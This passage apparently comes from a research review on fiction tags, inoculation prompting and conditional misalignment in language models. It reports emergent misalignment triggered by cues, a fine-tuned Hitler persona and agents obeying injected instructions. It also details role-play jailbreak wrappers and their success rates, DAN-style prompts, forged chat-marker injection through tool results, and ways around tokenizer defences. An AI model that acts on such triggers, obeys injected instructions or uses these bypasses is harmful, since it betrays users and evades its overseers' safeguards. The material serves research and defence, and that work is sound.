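For GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data lowered the rate under the coding format by less than 3 points. The helpful conversations made the model safe in ordinary chat but barely reduced the coding format's effect, presumably because they looked nothing like the coding tasks. Backdoor dilution, described earlier, was more effective because it paired the trigger with clean answers.

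Code templates other than the original one also raised the misalignment rate, as did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though the note had a smaller effect on GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced the insecure code with bad security advice, a request to explain things to a beginner became a cue.

Training data that gave a good reason for the bad behaviour did not fully prevent the problem. In another dataset, users asked for insecure code for legitimate purposes such as teaching, and an earlier study had found no emergent misalignment in models trained on it. Dubiński and colleagues put general questions with a similar classroom framing to a GPT-4.1 model trained on this dataset, and 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

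### Adding good examples afterwards

A developer who discovers bad training data may try to correct the model with more training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models entirely on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. With 10,000 examples, the later training nearly solved the problem for GPT-4o, which was misaligned in 0.41% of its answers under the coding format. That was about ten times its rate on plain questions, but amounts to ten or so answers at most.

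The remedy worked less well in other models. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to plain questions after the same 10,000 examples, but it still showed substantial misalignment when prompts used the coding format. Some misalignment remained in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 examples. A developer who tested either model only with plain questions would have thought the misalignment was gone.

### Instructions that work when reversed

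After inoculation prompting, even instructions that ask for good behaviour can trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues repeated Tan and colleagues' insecure-code experiment with eight GPT-4.1 models, again using a training prompt that described a malicious assistant. Misaligned answers returned under prompts that described the assistant as honest or truth-seeking, and were especially common under one that encouraged the model to offend people. The original GPT-4.1 and versions trained on secure code stayed aligned under all of these harmless prompts.

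For a 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions carried the same unusual formatting instruction. An answer like "Wagner" is harmless in itself, but a model trained on this data inferred the persona from the biographical clues and linked it to the format. When the formatting instruction was present, the model sometimes called itself Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

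Dubiński and colleagues tried to block this by adding an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. It worked in nine of ten training runs. The table shows how often models called themselves Hitler when asked their name. The formatting instruction was present in every case.

| System prompt in the test | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
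| None | 31% | almost never |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | nearly 100% |
| A request to be funny in role-play | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the run |

The second row shows that inoculation made the prompt a powerful trigger. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The third row is harder to interpret, because the request for humour had a strong effect even without inoculation. Broader misalignment rose much less, from 6% with no system prompt to 13% with the inoculation prompt. The researchers saw no unusual behaviour without the formatting instruction, so the original cue still mattered.

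A different inoculation prompt, which asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have, produced a much narrower trigger. With no system prompt, none of the models trained this way called themselves Hitler. The exact prompt raised the rate to 90%, and some close paraphrases also worked, but the persona did not appear when either "well-known" or "20th-century" was deleted. The trigger may have been narrower because this prompt described the hidden character more precisely, but that is a guess based on only two prompts.

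*Inoculation Adapters* separately tested several kinds of resemblance that might trigger the unwanted trait. In three set-ups with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, the test prompts negated the inoculation prompt, used its keywords harmlessly, named a job related to the training topic, or copied its sentence structure with unrelated adjectives. The trait leaked under all four kinds of prompt, and replacing the inoculation prompt with a removable set of extra weights greatly reduced the leaks. The result for sentence structure makes it more plausible that the cue words in the quarantine experiment worked partly because of the sentence around them.

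### Resemblance inside the network

A prompt's wording doesn't reliably predict whether it will set off the gated behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked whether the network's internal state predicts this better. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of harmful advice, always under a prompt describing a malicious assistant. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

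The researchers then tried 18 system prompts and recorded the network's internal state just before each answer began. They scored each prompt by

s(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the internal state for question q under prompt t, and μ is the average state across the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. A separate text-comparison model also scored how similar each prompt was to the training prompt in wording and meaning. A second experiment used a harmless trait, writing in capital letters. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the strength of the returning behaviour.

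| Behaviour and model size | Internal state | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The prompts in the second experiment help explain the negative numbers. Some asked the model to write like a town crier or an emergency alert, which suggests capitals without mentioning them. Others told it not to use capitals, so their wording resembled the training prompt but their meaning was the opposite.

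These are correlations, and Kwon and colleagues did not alter the internal state to see whether the behaviour changed with it. Even so, a developer who has the network's parameters could use the measure to record the state that a fiction tag produces. They could then search for ordinary prompts that produce a similar state, without guessing which words might matter.

### The effect of changing the prompt

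In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke tested whether conditionalisation explains part of inoculation prompting's success. If it does, removing the inoculation prompt at test time should weaken everything the model learned under it, including the traits the developer wants to keep.

They reran experiments from both original papers on inoculation prompting, using seven set-ups and two main controls. The first control replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about the planet Venus. Irrelevant sentences weakened at least some traits in most of the set-ups, which should not have happened if only the prompt's meaning mattered. In the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, however, they made the traits carry over more strongly. In several set-ups, merely testing with a different neutral system prompt from the one used in training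 lowered the measured misalignment.

The second control used thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so the model could not rely on any single sentence. The wanted trait often returned, but in most set-ups some of the unwanted trait returned too. For models trained on insecure code, rewording the prompt eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment.

Each data point came from a single training run, and the size of the effect varied so much that Riché and Warncke could not say how much of inoculation's success it explains. They think genuine inoculation accounts for most of the benefit when the method performs well. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports this view with a test on three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of which had alignment documents in their pretraining data. Strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to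 0.2% or 0.3%, and prompts that asked for the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the researchers kept the inoculation prompt in place for the test, so a change of prompt between training and testing cannot explain all of it.

A fiction tag is also a fixed feature of its training text, so the same caution applies when a developer tests a model without the tag. The model could appear safer partly because the test prompts look unlike the tagged documents, and that part of its apparent safety would shrink as prompts came to resemble them.

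### Training on the model's own answers

Most of these experiments used off-policy training, in which a model learns from text it did not write. On-policy training, which uses the model's own answers, should require smaller changes to the network. Dubiński and colleagues compared the two by training GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, given under a prompt that requested them. When another model, Qwen3-32B, had written the answers, the same prompt later produced misaligned replies to general questions 21.6% of the time. Training on GPT-4.1's own answers reduced this to 11.6%, and harmless or reversed versions of the prompt no longer had any effect.

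On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In another test of both models, conditional misalignment grew as the training text became less probable under the model being trained.

Written reasoning also helped. Under the exact prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a misalignment rate of 18.4% after training on another model's plain answers, and 3.1% after training on answers that included step-by-step reasoning, such as a remark that the user wanted a wrong answer. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the answers that followed it, the rate was 6.3%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the model seeing the reasoning.

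Neither measure is easy to apply to tagged fiction, because people wrote the stories long before the model existed, and novels rarely include an explanation that a murderous computer is only playing a villain on request.

### Untagged prompts that resemble tagged stories

The models in these experiments often responded to part of the training context when the rest was missing. Given an untagged, story-like prompt, a real network would therefore probably act badly more often than the 5% that the earlier worked example gave for perfect tagging. A model trained without labels has the same weakness, but a tag could make that weakness harder to notice by improving the model's answers to plain questions.

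The amount of overlap depends on what the developer leaves untagged. Factual articles about well-behaved AIs might act like the helpful conversations in the insecure-code experiment, improving ordinary chat without weakening the association between stories and bad AIs. Untagged stories about well-behaved AIs should weaken that association more, just as questions about real inventors corrected Tülu 3 because they had the same form as the misleading ones. A developer could leave these stories untagged by using a negative token only for stories about misbehaving AIs, but not under a rule that tags all fiction.

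The measured rates probably do not carry over, because Dubiński and colleagues, like the researchers who planted backdoors, trained their models directly on the bad behaviour. But cues that suggest fiction are much more common than poisonous fish recipes. A company might tell its AI agent that a newer system will replace it tomorrow, or leave an engineer's secret in the agent's email, without meaning to set up a story. Testing pairs of tasks that differ only in details like these would reveal a leak that plain questions miss.

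## Role-play and fictional framing as a substitute for the tag

The leaks in the last set of experiments depended on something specific in the training data, such as poisonous fish recipes or a coding template. Role-play framing asks a model in ordinary words to speak as a character or within a story. It doesn't need such specific data, because every large model has been trained on a great deal of fiction, and developers also train some chat models to play characters on request.

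### Conditioning without a token

A language model receives only text, so it has to infer what kind of source the text comes from. An ideal predictor would consider every possible source s and give a continuation y of the prompt x the probability

p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) × p(y | s, x)

Post-training makes the assistant persona by far the most probable source of the reply to a plain question in a chat window. A prompt that describes a spaceship and stops just as its computer is about to speak makes a science-fiction writer a more probable source, which changes the likely continuations. The story-like prompts in the earlier worked example worked this way.

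A chat model can also produce the same words by following instructions. When asked to play a villain, the assistant persona can do so as an actor would, without taking on the villain's aims. The output often doesn't reveal which happened.

As with a fiction tag, the model might write a harmless story about a bad AI, or it might act as one against the user. It might also write a story in which a character's dialogue contains working instructions for attacking a real system, which a reader could copy and use.

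A fiction tag is mainly meant to keep a model from acting as a bad AI. Research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse) mostly measures whether the model gives usable instructions. A high success rate for a role-play jailbreak therefore doesn't show that the model became the character.

### Role-play among the jailbreaks

One of the best-known early jailbreaks, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), came from an online community, according to *LJ-Bench* (2026). It asks the model to ignore the moral limits that apply to AI and to play another AI without the assistant's restrictions. This character closely resembles the fictional AIs that a tag would label.

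*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) cites persona attacks from 2023 and attacks using invented scenarios from 2024. In 2024, a system called GUARD automated the writing of jailbreak prompts by having several language models play roles and work together.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families. Role-play belongs to the family of impersonation and fictional scenarios, which also includes stories, jokes and harmless-looking contexts such as academic research. The other families are privilege escalation, persuasion, overloading the model with complex tasks, disguising the text, setting goals against each other, and data poisoning. The researchers refined this scheme using 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian language model. They note that people often combine techniques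 and that role-play is among the most common.

Privilege escalation is the family most like tag injection. In these prompts, the user claims that the model is in a special mode, such as a developer mode, where its usual limits don't apply. The "sandbox" and "simulation" prompts in the quarantine experiment were similar, except that training had given the model a reason to respond to them.

### Why role-play might work

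Giarrusso and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training doesn't cover some kinds of input that the model can understand. Role-play seems to exploit mainly competing objectives, since users also want the model to play characters well.

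*Foot In The Door* (2024) instead classifies role-play as a way of changing the model's self-perception, which is the persona explanation. The new role may be a character without morals, or a police officer or detective whose work involves crime. The paper separately lists prompts that change how the model perceives the question, for example by presenting it as a scientific problem. If fiction worked this way, the model would comply because it failed to recognise the harm.

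These accounts lead to different predictions. If the character matters most, describing it should have the largest effect. If the story hides the harm, the network's internal activity should no longer differ between harmful and harmless requests. If goals compete, that difference should remain but affect the answer less.

### Taking role-play prompts apart

Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment provides evidence on all of these predictions. They kept each harmful request the same and varied only the text around it. They wrote four of these surrounding texts, or wrappers, which presented the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. Each wrapper had three removable parts:

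- a persona, consisting of a professional role and an assignment
- a scenario that introduced the request as part of a situation
- a closing instruction that set out the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

The researchers tested all eight combinations on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using requests from two public benchmarks, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. Another language model judged whether each answer gave concrete help with something harmful. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each row leaves out answers that neither refused nor gave such help.

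| Text around the harmful request | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instruction | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instruction | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instruction | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The full wrapper produced harmful help 80% of the time. If the effects of its three parts had simply added up, the rate would have been about 36%. Adding the scenario raised the rate by 5.4 percentage points for a plain request, but by 39.4 points for one that already had the closing instruction. The persona was the easiest part to do without, since it added 3.7 points by itself and 14.4 when the other two parts were present.

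A fourth model, Qwen3 14B, was even more vulnerable. On one of the benchmarks, the full wrapper raised its rate of harmful help from 0% to 97.3%. Letting the model reason before answering barely reduced this vulnerability. In a smaller test on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the security-exercise wrapper raised the rate from 2.5% to 34.2%.

The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers across the four models as uncertain. If every uncertain or unclassified answer were counted against the effect being measured, adding either the scenario or the closing instruction to the other would still increase harmful help somewhat, but the persona's additional effect could disappear or reverse.

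### What happened to harm recognition

The researchers also measured whether the wrappers hid the harm from the model. They recorded the network's internal activity at the request itself and at the few tokens that introduce the assistant's reply. At each place, they subtracted the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Let r be this difference for plain requests and δ the difference for wrapped requests. The score

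ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

is 1 if the wrapper leaves the original difference at full strength and 0 if nothing remains in that direction.

When a wrapper had overturned a refusal, the score on one benchmark in the later layers of the three smaller models fell from between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request to between 0.09 and 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model refused despite the wrapper, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. The network still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but much more weakly at the start of the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation.

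Part of the gap arises because a token's internal activity in these networks depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a closing instruction can't affect activity at the request. But the persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request, so they could have weakened the distinction there.

To test whether activity at the start of the reply affects refusal, the researchers edited that activity without changing the prompt. Restoring the missing part of the difference brought refusal back, to 100% in some settings. Removing the difference from plain requests made models stop refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. These are best-case results because the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests. Restoring the missing part also didn't always work. With Qwen3, it raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points for the security exercise but by only 0.2 for the military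 briefing.

Reversing a wrapper's effect could also make a model less useful. An edit that counteracted the scenario raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. A narrower edit to Llama replaced the output of three attention heads, components that combine information from different tokens. This cut the rate of harmful help by 56.2 points and barely changed refusals of harmless requests. But many of Llama's answers to those harmless requests were already incoherent or irrelevant, so this is weak evidence that the edit preserves useful answers.

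The results favor the idea that role-play gives the model competing goals over the idea that it simply hides the harm. This is particularly so because the closing instruction, which tells the model what to produce, had the largest effect by itself. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models gave harmful answers to role-play prompts even though their written reasoning mentioned the risk.

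The results fit the persona explanation less well, but this was not a strong test of it because every wrapper cast the model as a human professional rather than a fictional AI. Playing a murderous computer might have a stronger effect than playing a military analyst because the model already identifies as an AI.

### Fiction, reality and known characters

A model might behave badly in a story because it treats the consequences as unreal. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which places models in simulated crimes, includes a test of this. The researchers varied whether they told a model that a user carries out its plans in the real world, and whether they added a claim about responsibility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in 4.5% of runs without either claim and in 73.2% with both. Claude Haiku 4.5 already refused in 91.8% of runs without either claim. The other six models never refused.

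The models' stated beliefs did not explain this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never rated the claim about the real world as credible, yet it refused far more often when given it. DeepSeek-R1 accepted one version of the claim in 94.5% of runs and never refused. So for some models, removing the fictional frame would not restore caution. All the named models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

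Role-play could also summon a particular AI character. The usual example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists published their conversations with Sydney, and a model trained on them could copy its tone on request, but that would only show that the model had learned the conversations. The evidence would be stronger if a model given only Sydney's name showed traits that the prompt didn't mention, especially in its actions during an unrelated task.

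The better-documented cases arose in training. The deceptive AI persona that Anthropic reported in Claude 4 came from the company's published research, and nobody had asked the model to play it. The Hitler persona shows that a prompt can call up a known character without naming it, but only after fine-tuning has linked the character to a format.

### How well current models resist

Old persona prompts no longer work well on leading models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

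| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates, including DAN-style role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite of the request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewrites, guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row combines role-play with encodings and other disguises, so it gives only an upper limit on role-play's success rate. Each template accounted for a sixth of the attempts, so even if every success had come from role-play, that rate would have been about 1% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5.

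The persuasive rewrites are better evidence of what a determined user can do. They use role-play, hypothetical situations and appeals to authority, worded to fit the request. Franco found that they worked about as well on Fable 5.1 as a search that used the model's replies, even though Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models. However, he used a newer attacking model against it, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that protect a deployed product.

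Anthropic's own reports describe a similar weakness. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that failures in several areas were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that reviewers found the model somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when someone called the request an academic or historical exercise.

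Neither report gives a success rate for role-play alone. For harmful requests in general, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one Anthropic uses in its consumer app. A system prompt can therefore prevent many failures, but companies that build their own products on the model have to write their own.

These figures all concern harmful content. A model asked to play an evil computer could refuse every dangerous request and still adopt the computer's aims in a task that looks harmless.

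### Role-play compared with a tag

Role-play framing needs no special access, unlike tag injection, and is much harder to filter. Software can search for a reserved token and remove it, but a fictional frame has no fixed wording, and Franco concludes that filters that check only surface features will have difficulty with attacks of this kind. A filter that blocked every story about a dangerous AI would mostly block ordinary requests for fiction.

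A tag should be more consistent than role-play, at least when training has tied it closely to a behaviour. Lee and colleagues' biology token restored nearly all the hidden answers when it was in the right position. The effect of role-play varies more with the model and the wording. Llama 3.1 8B refused 1% of one benchmark's harmful requests under the military wrapper and 21% under the historical one. But role-play lets a user choose the character's traits, while a tag calls up whatever mixture of characters appeared in the tagged stories.

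Labelling the training data doesn't seem to be enough by itself to block role-play prompts. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning a model on ordinary tasks, including conditional training with a control token and inoculation prompting. They then tried five jailbreaks on the fine-tuned models, including DAN and another role-play prompt. The table gives the attacks' average success rate against Llama 3.1 8B across all five jailbreaks and various amounts of training, with margins of error between 1.2 and 1.9 points.

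| Fine-tuning method | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Conditional, with a control token | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

The averages are too close to favour any of these methods. As training on mathematics continued, the model became vulnerable to DAN more slowly with either conditional training or inoculation prompting than with ordinary fine-tuning. The control token marked text as safe or unsafe, not as fiction, and the researchers introduced it only in fine-tuning. A fiction tag present throughout pretraining could therefore behave differently.

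### The cost to writers

Making a model resist role-play can also make it worse at fiction. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters, split equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another language model listed each performance's departures from the character and rated their severity. Each score starts at 5, loses points for each departure and gains a small bonus for longer dialogue.

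The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not outright malicious. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, often replacing them with crude aggression. It made little difference whether the prompt told the model that it was the character or that it was playing the role.

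Yi and colleagues attribute models' weakness at playing villains to safety training, and found that highly safety-aligned models did especially poorly. Villains may also be harder to play for other reasons. The weakness would matter to someone writing a story about an AI, because a convincing rogue computer usually has to deceive people calmly over a long period. If the model has it shout threats instead, the story is worse but no safer.

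A fiction tag might ease this conflict. A developer could supply it automatically in a writing tool and leave it out of an assistant that manages email, so that only the writing tool had easy access to the villains. Role-play prompts would still work to some extent in both products. The developer would also have to decide which dark scenes count as failures, since a real novelist might type much the same request as an attacker. Franco's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 27.6% of the time when the request involved violence or gore, and he gives a novelist writing a violent scene as an example of the framing that worked.

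## Who can insert a reserved token

Anyone who can write a prompt can try role-play, but tag injection works only if the reserved token itself reaches the network. Who can insert that token depends on who controls the tokenizer, the program that turns text into the numbers a network takes as input. A developer who supplied a fiction tag only inside a writing tool would need to know who else could put it into a prompt.

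### From typed characters to identifiers

A tokenizer usually starts by searching the text for strings listed in a table of added tokens and replacing each match with that token's identifier, a whole number. It then splits the remaining text into words and pieces of words, which have their own identifiers. The network uses each identifier to look up an embedding.

The open model Qwen3, for example, marks the start of each message with a reserved token whose printed name has twelve characters. If the tokenizer finds those characters in its table of reserved tokens, the network receives one identifier and looks up one embedding. If the tokenizer skips the table, the same characters become six ordinary tokens, each with its own embedding. A text-only log looks the same in both cases.

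Only E[i] carries the full trained meaning, because that vector appeared wherever the developer placed the marker in training and the rest of the network learned to respond to it. The six pieces appeared in all kinds of other text. A model may still recognise the spelling, especially if web pages about chatbots quoted it, but it has to work out what the pieces mean together.

Software libraries differ in how they handle special tokens typed into text. The documentation for Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* lists keeping them whole as one of a tokenizer's tasks, while code from PyTorch deliberately encodes them as regular text. OpenAI's tiktoken library raises an error by default when it finds one. A comment in its source code (copy hosted by GeneNetwork) warns that people can use special tokens to trick a model. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes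 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy comparing the problem to SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command.

A training label can be ordinary text instead of a reserved token. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used web addresses as labels, so anyone could prompt the model for text like Wikipedia's by typing Wikipedia's address. Doing so reduced toxic output even in a model trained without the labels, though it worked better in the model trained with them. Anyone could supply a fiction tag written in ordinary words just as easily.

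### Four levels of access

| Who | Can they supply a reserved token? | Who can stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Only if the service converts typed markers into reserved tokens | The service provider |
| Developer with raw prompt access | Yes, if the service converts markers or accepts identifiers | The service provider |
| Author of a web page or tool output that an agent reads | Only if the agent's software converts markers in retrieved text | Whoever runs the agent's tokenizer |
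| Someone who holds the weights | Yes | Nobody, after release |

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded open chat models, and every one turned a typed marker into its reserved identifier. If a company runs such a model with default settings, its chat users can therefore insert reserved tokens. The provider of a closed model can keep the tag's printed name secret, but anyone who downloads an open model can read it in the model's files.

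Rejecting every message that contains a reserved token inconveniences people who have good reasons to write one. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, the user krzysztop asked how to get files from a course on language models past such a block. Someone replied that the block was intended to prevent prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads).

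A chat user who gets the token through may still be unable to put it in the right place. Lee and colleagues' biology token, for example, did not unlock answers when placed in the user's message, but worked at the start of the model's reply. Developers often have more control. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) considers services that let customers write the start of the reply.

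Some software also accepts token identifiers instead of text. Yang and colleagues point out that no tokenizer defence can stop a caller who supplies identifiers directly, but a provider could check the identifiers and reject any request that contains the tag. It would need to run the same check on customers' fine-tuning examples.

The third case differs because the person who supplies the token isn't the person using the model. Someone could hide a marker in a web page or an email that another person's agent later reads. When a tool result contains a marker, vLLM, popular software for running open models, passes it to the network as the reserved token.

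### What the identifier adds to a forged marker

No published study appears to have tried this with a fiction tag, but researchers have measured it with the markers that separate chat messages. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents that read a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. The forged text closed the tool result, opened a system message containing the instruction, and then opened a new user message. An attack succeeded if the agent called the tool the attacker had named.

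The researchers kept the text of each prompt identical and changed only whether the model received the markers as reserved tokens or as ordinary pieces. Splitting the markers made the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, so they broke up ordinary words in the comparison prompts to add the same number of tokens and rule out an effect of length. The last column below gives the success rate when they replaced the markers with plain labels such as "System:".

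| Model | Attacker's aim | Reserved tokens | Ordinary pieces | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Stealing data | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Stealing data | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | Stealing data | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% |
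| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Stealing data | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% |

In three of the four model families, encoding the markers as ordinary pieces cut the success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. In Qwen3-8B, the drop was 8 points or less. The model seems to have detected the forged message from its text while reasoning, because the drop for direct harm grew to about 50 points when the researchers turned reasoning off.

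An earlier experiment found that splitting the markers made no difference to Qwen3-8B, but it measured the probability of the attacker's tool call, which was so close to 100% that it could hardly show a change. The identifier also mattered in longer tasks, where the attacker's goal had to be fully carried out. Splitting the markers in those tasks lowered the attacker's success rate by 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points for Qwen3-32B.

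Zhan, Song and colleagues also kept the reserved tokens but replaced their embeddings. In Llama, the embedding of the nearest ordinary token worked as well as the original (98.4% against 98.2%). The average embedding of the marker's pieces reached only 58.4%, but a different reserved token's embedding reached 96.1%, so the model seems to respond to something that several vectors share.

Post-training appears to give chat markers this power. The researchers compared three base models with their chat versions, and only the chat versions favoured the reserved marker over the same marker split into pieces. A fiction tag would get its meaning from stories in pretraining, and it would signal a kind of text rather than a new instruction. The drop of 39 to 66 points shows how much an identifier can matter, but the figure for a fiction tag could differ.

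### Keeping typed text away from reserved identifiers

The standard remedy is an option in Hugging Face's tokenizer software that encodes special tokens in text as ordinary pieces, but it covers only tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Zhan, Song and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option left markers for tool use or reasoning exposed. Forged messages built only from exposed tool markers had success rates 9 to 20 points higher when the markers were encoded as reserved tokens than as ordinary pieces.

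Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in 56.6% of the tokenizers they tested. A developer who releases a model with a fiction tag would therefore need to declare the tag a special token, and whoever runs the model would still need to turn the option on.

Their own defence, nameless tokenization, doesn't rely on that declaration. It empties the table of added tokens, so that no string leads to a reserved identifier, and has the software that lays out the conversation insert the identifiers directly. Let C be the set of reserved identifiers and T(t) the set that the tokenizer produces from a message t. The defence guarantees that

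T(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t

Nameless tokenization is lossless because every character of the message still reaches the model. Filters that delete markers also keep out reserved-token identifiers, but they damage text that discusses markers. In a test that asked models to copy, count or edit markers in a passage, accuracy was 59.9% with nameless tokenization, 8.5% with the standard tokenizer and 2.2% with deletion.

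The guarantee covers only token identifiers, so an attack can still succeed with text that looks like the marker. Yang and colleagues tested five models with an injected instruction to output a particular string. The first three rows below are averages across the models that support each attack. In the last two, the system prompt also told the model to ignore instructions in the user's message.

| Attack | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
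|---|---|---|
| Forged user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |
| Forged user message, Llama 3.1-8B, with warning | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Forged user message, Ministral 3-8B, with warning | 99.0% | 23.3% |

When the system prompt contained no warning, the forged user message usually worked even without the identifier. The same instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time with no marker and 93.0% of the time with a misspelled one. These drops are smaller than those in the other study because the instruction succeeded so easily that the identifier could add little. The identifier mattered much more when the system prompt included a warning.

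The defence made the forged system message more effective. Removing the identifiers left the attacker's instruction inside the user's message, where the models were more likely to follow it.

An attacker can also replace the marker with an ordinary token whose embedding is close to the reserved one. In Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, this was the best way around the tokenizer defence that Zhan, Song and colleagues tested. Across all four model families, the best replacement they found came within 2 to 12 points of the success rate without the defence. Finding such a token requires access to the model's embeddings, but anyone can then type it into a service that runs the same open model.

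Leading closed models are also vulnerable to typed imitations of reserved tokens. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues put fake user messages into tool results. The tokenizer treated the markers in these messages as ordinary text. On a set of office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's instruction in 29.7% of cases, about as often as when the real user gave the same instruction (28.6%). For the other five models, the fake message was between 63% and 96% as effective as the real one. The test didn't include any filtering that a deployed tool might apply.

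Typed imitations of a fiction tag would probably work less well than imitations of chat markers, which are widely documented. The fake messages also copied the way users write. A fiction tag's printed name can be kept out of the training text, so the model would have no spelling to recognise. In Africa and Holmes's experiment, a typed lookalike of their trained token brought back little of the dangerous advice. But a model can still associate the token's meaning with ordinary words that describe it, as happened with "quarantine".

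### Blocking the token at generation

A model could also produce the tag itself. If it has learned to predict the tag, it may do so when a conversation starts to resemble a story, and then continue as if the developer had inserted the tag. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* gives two reasons for using a new token instead of an English label, and one is that the model can be prevented from producing it.

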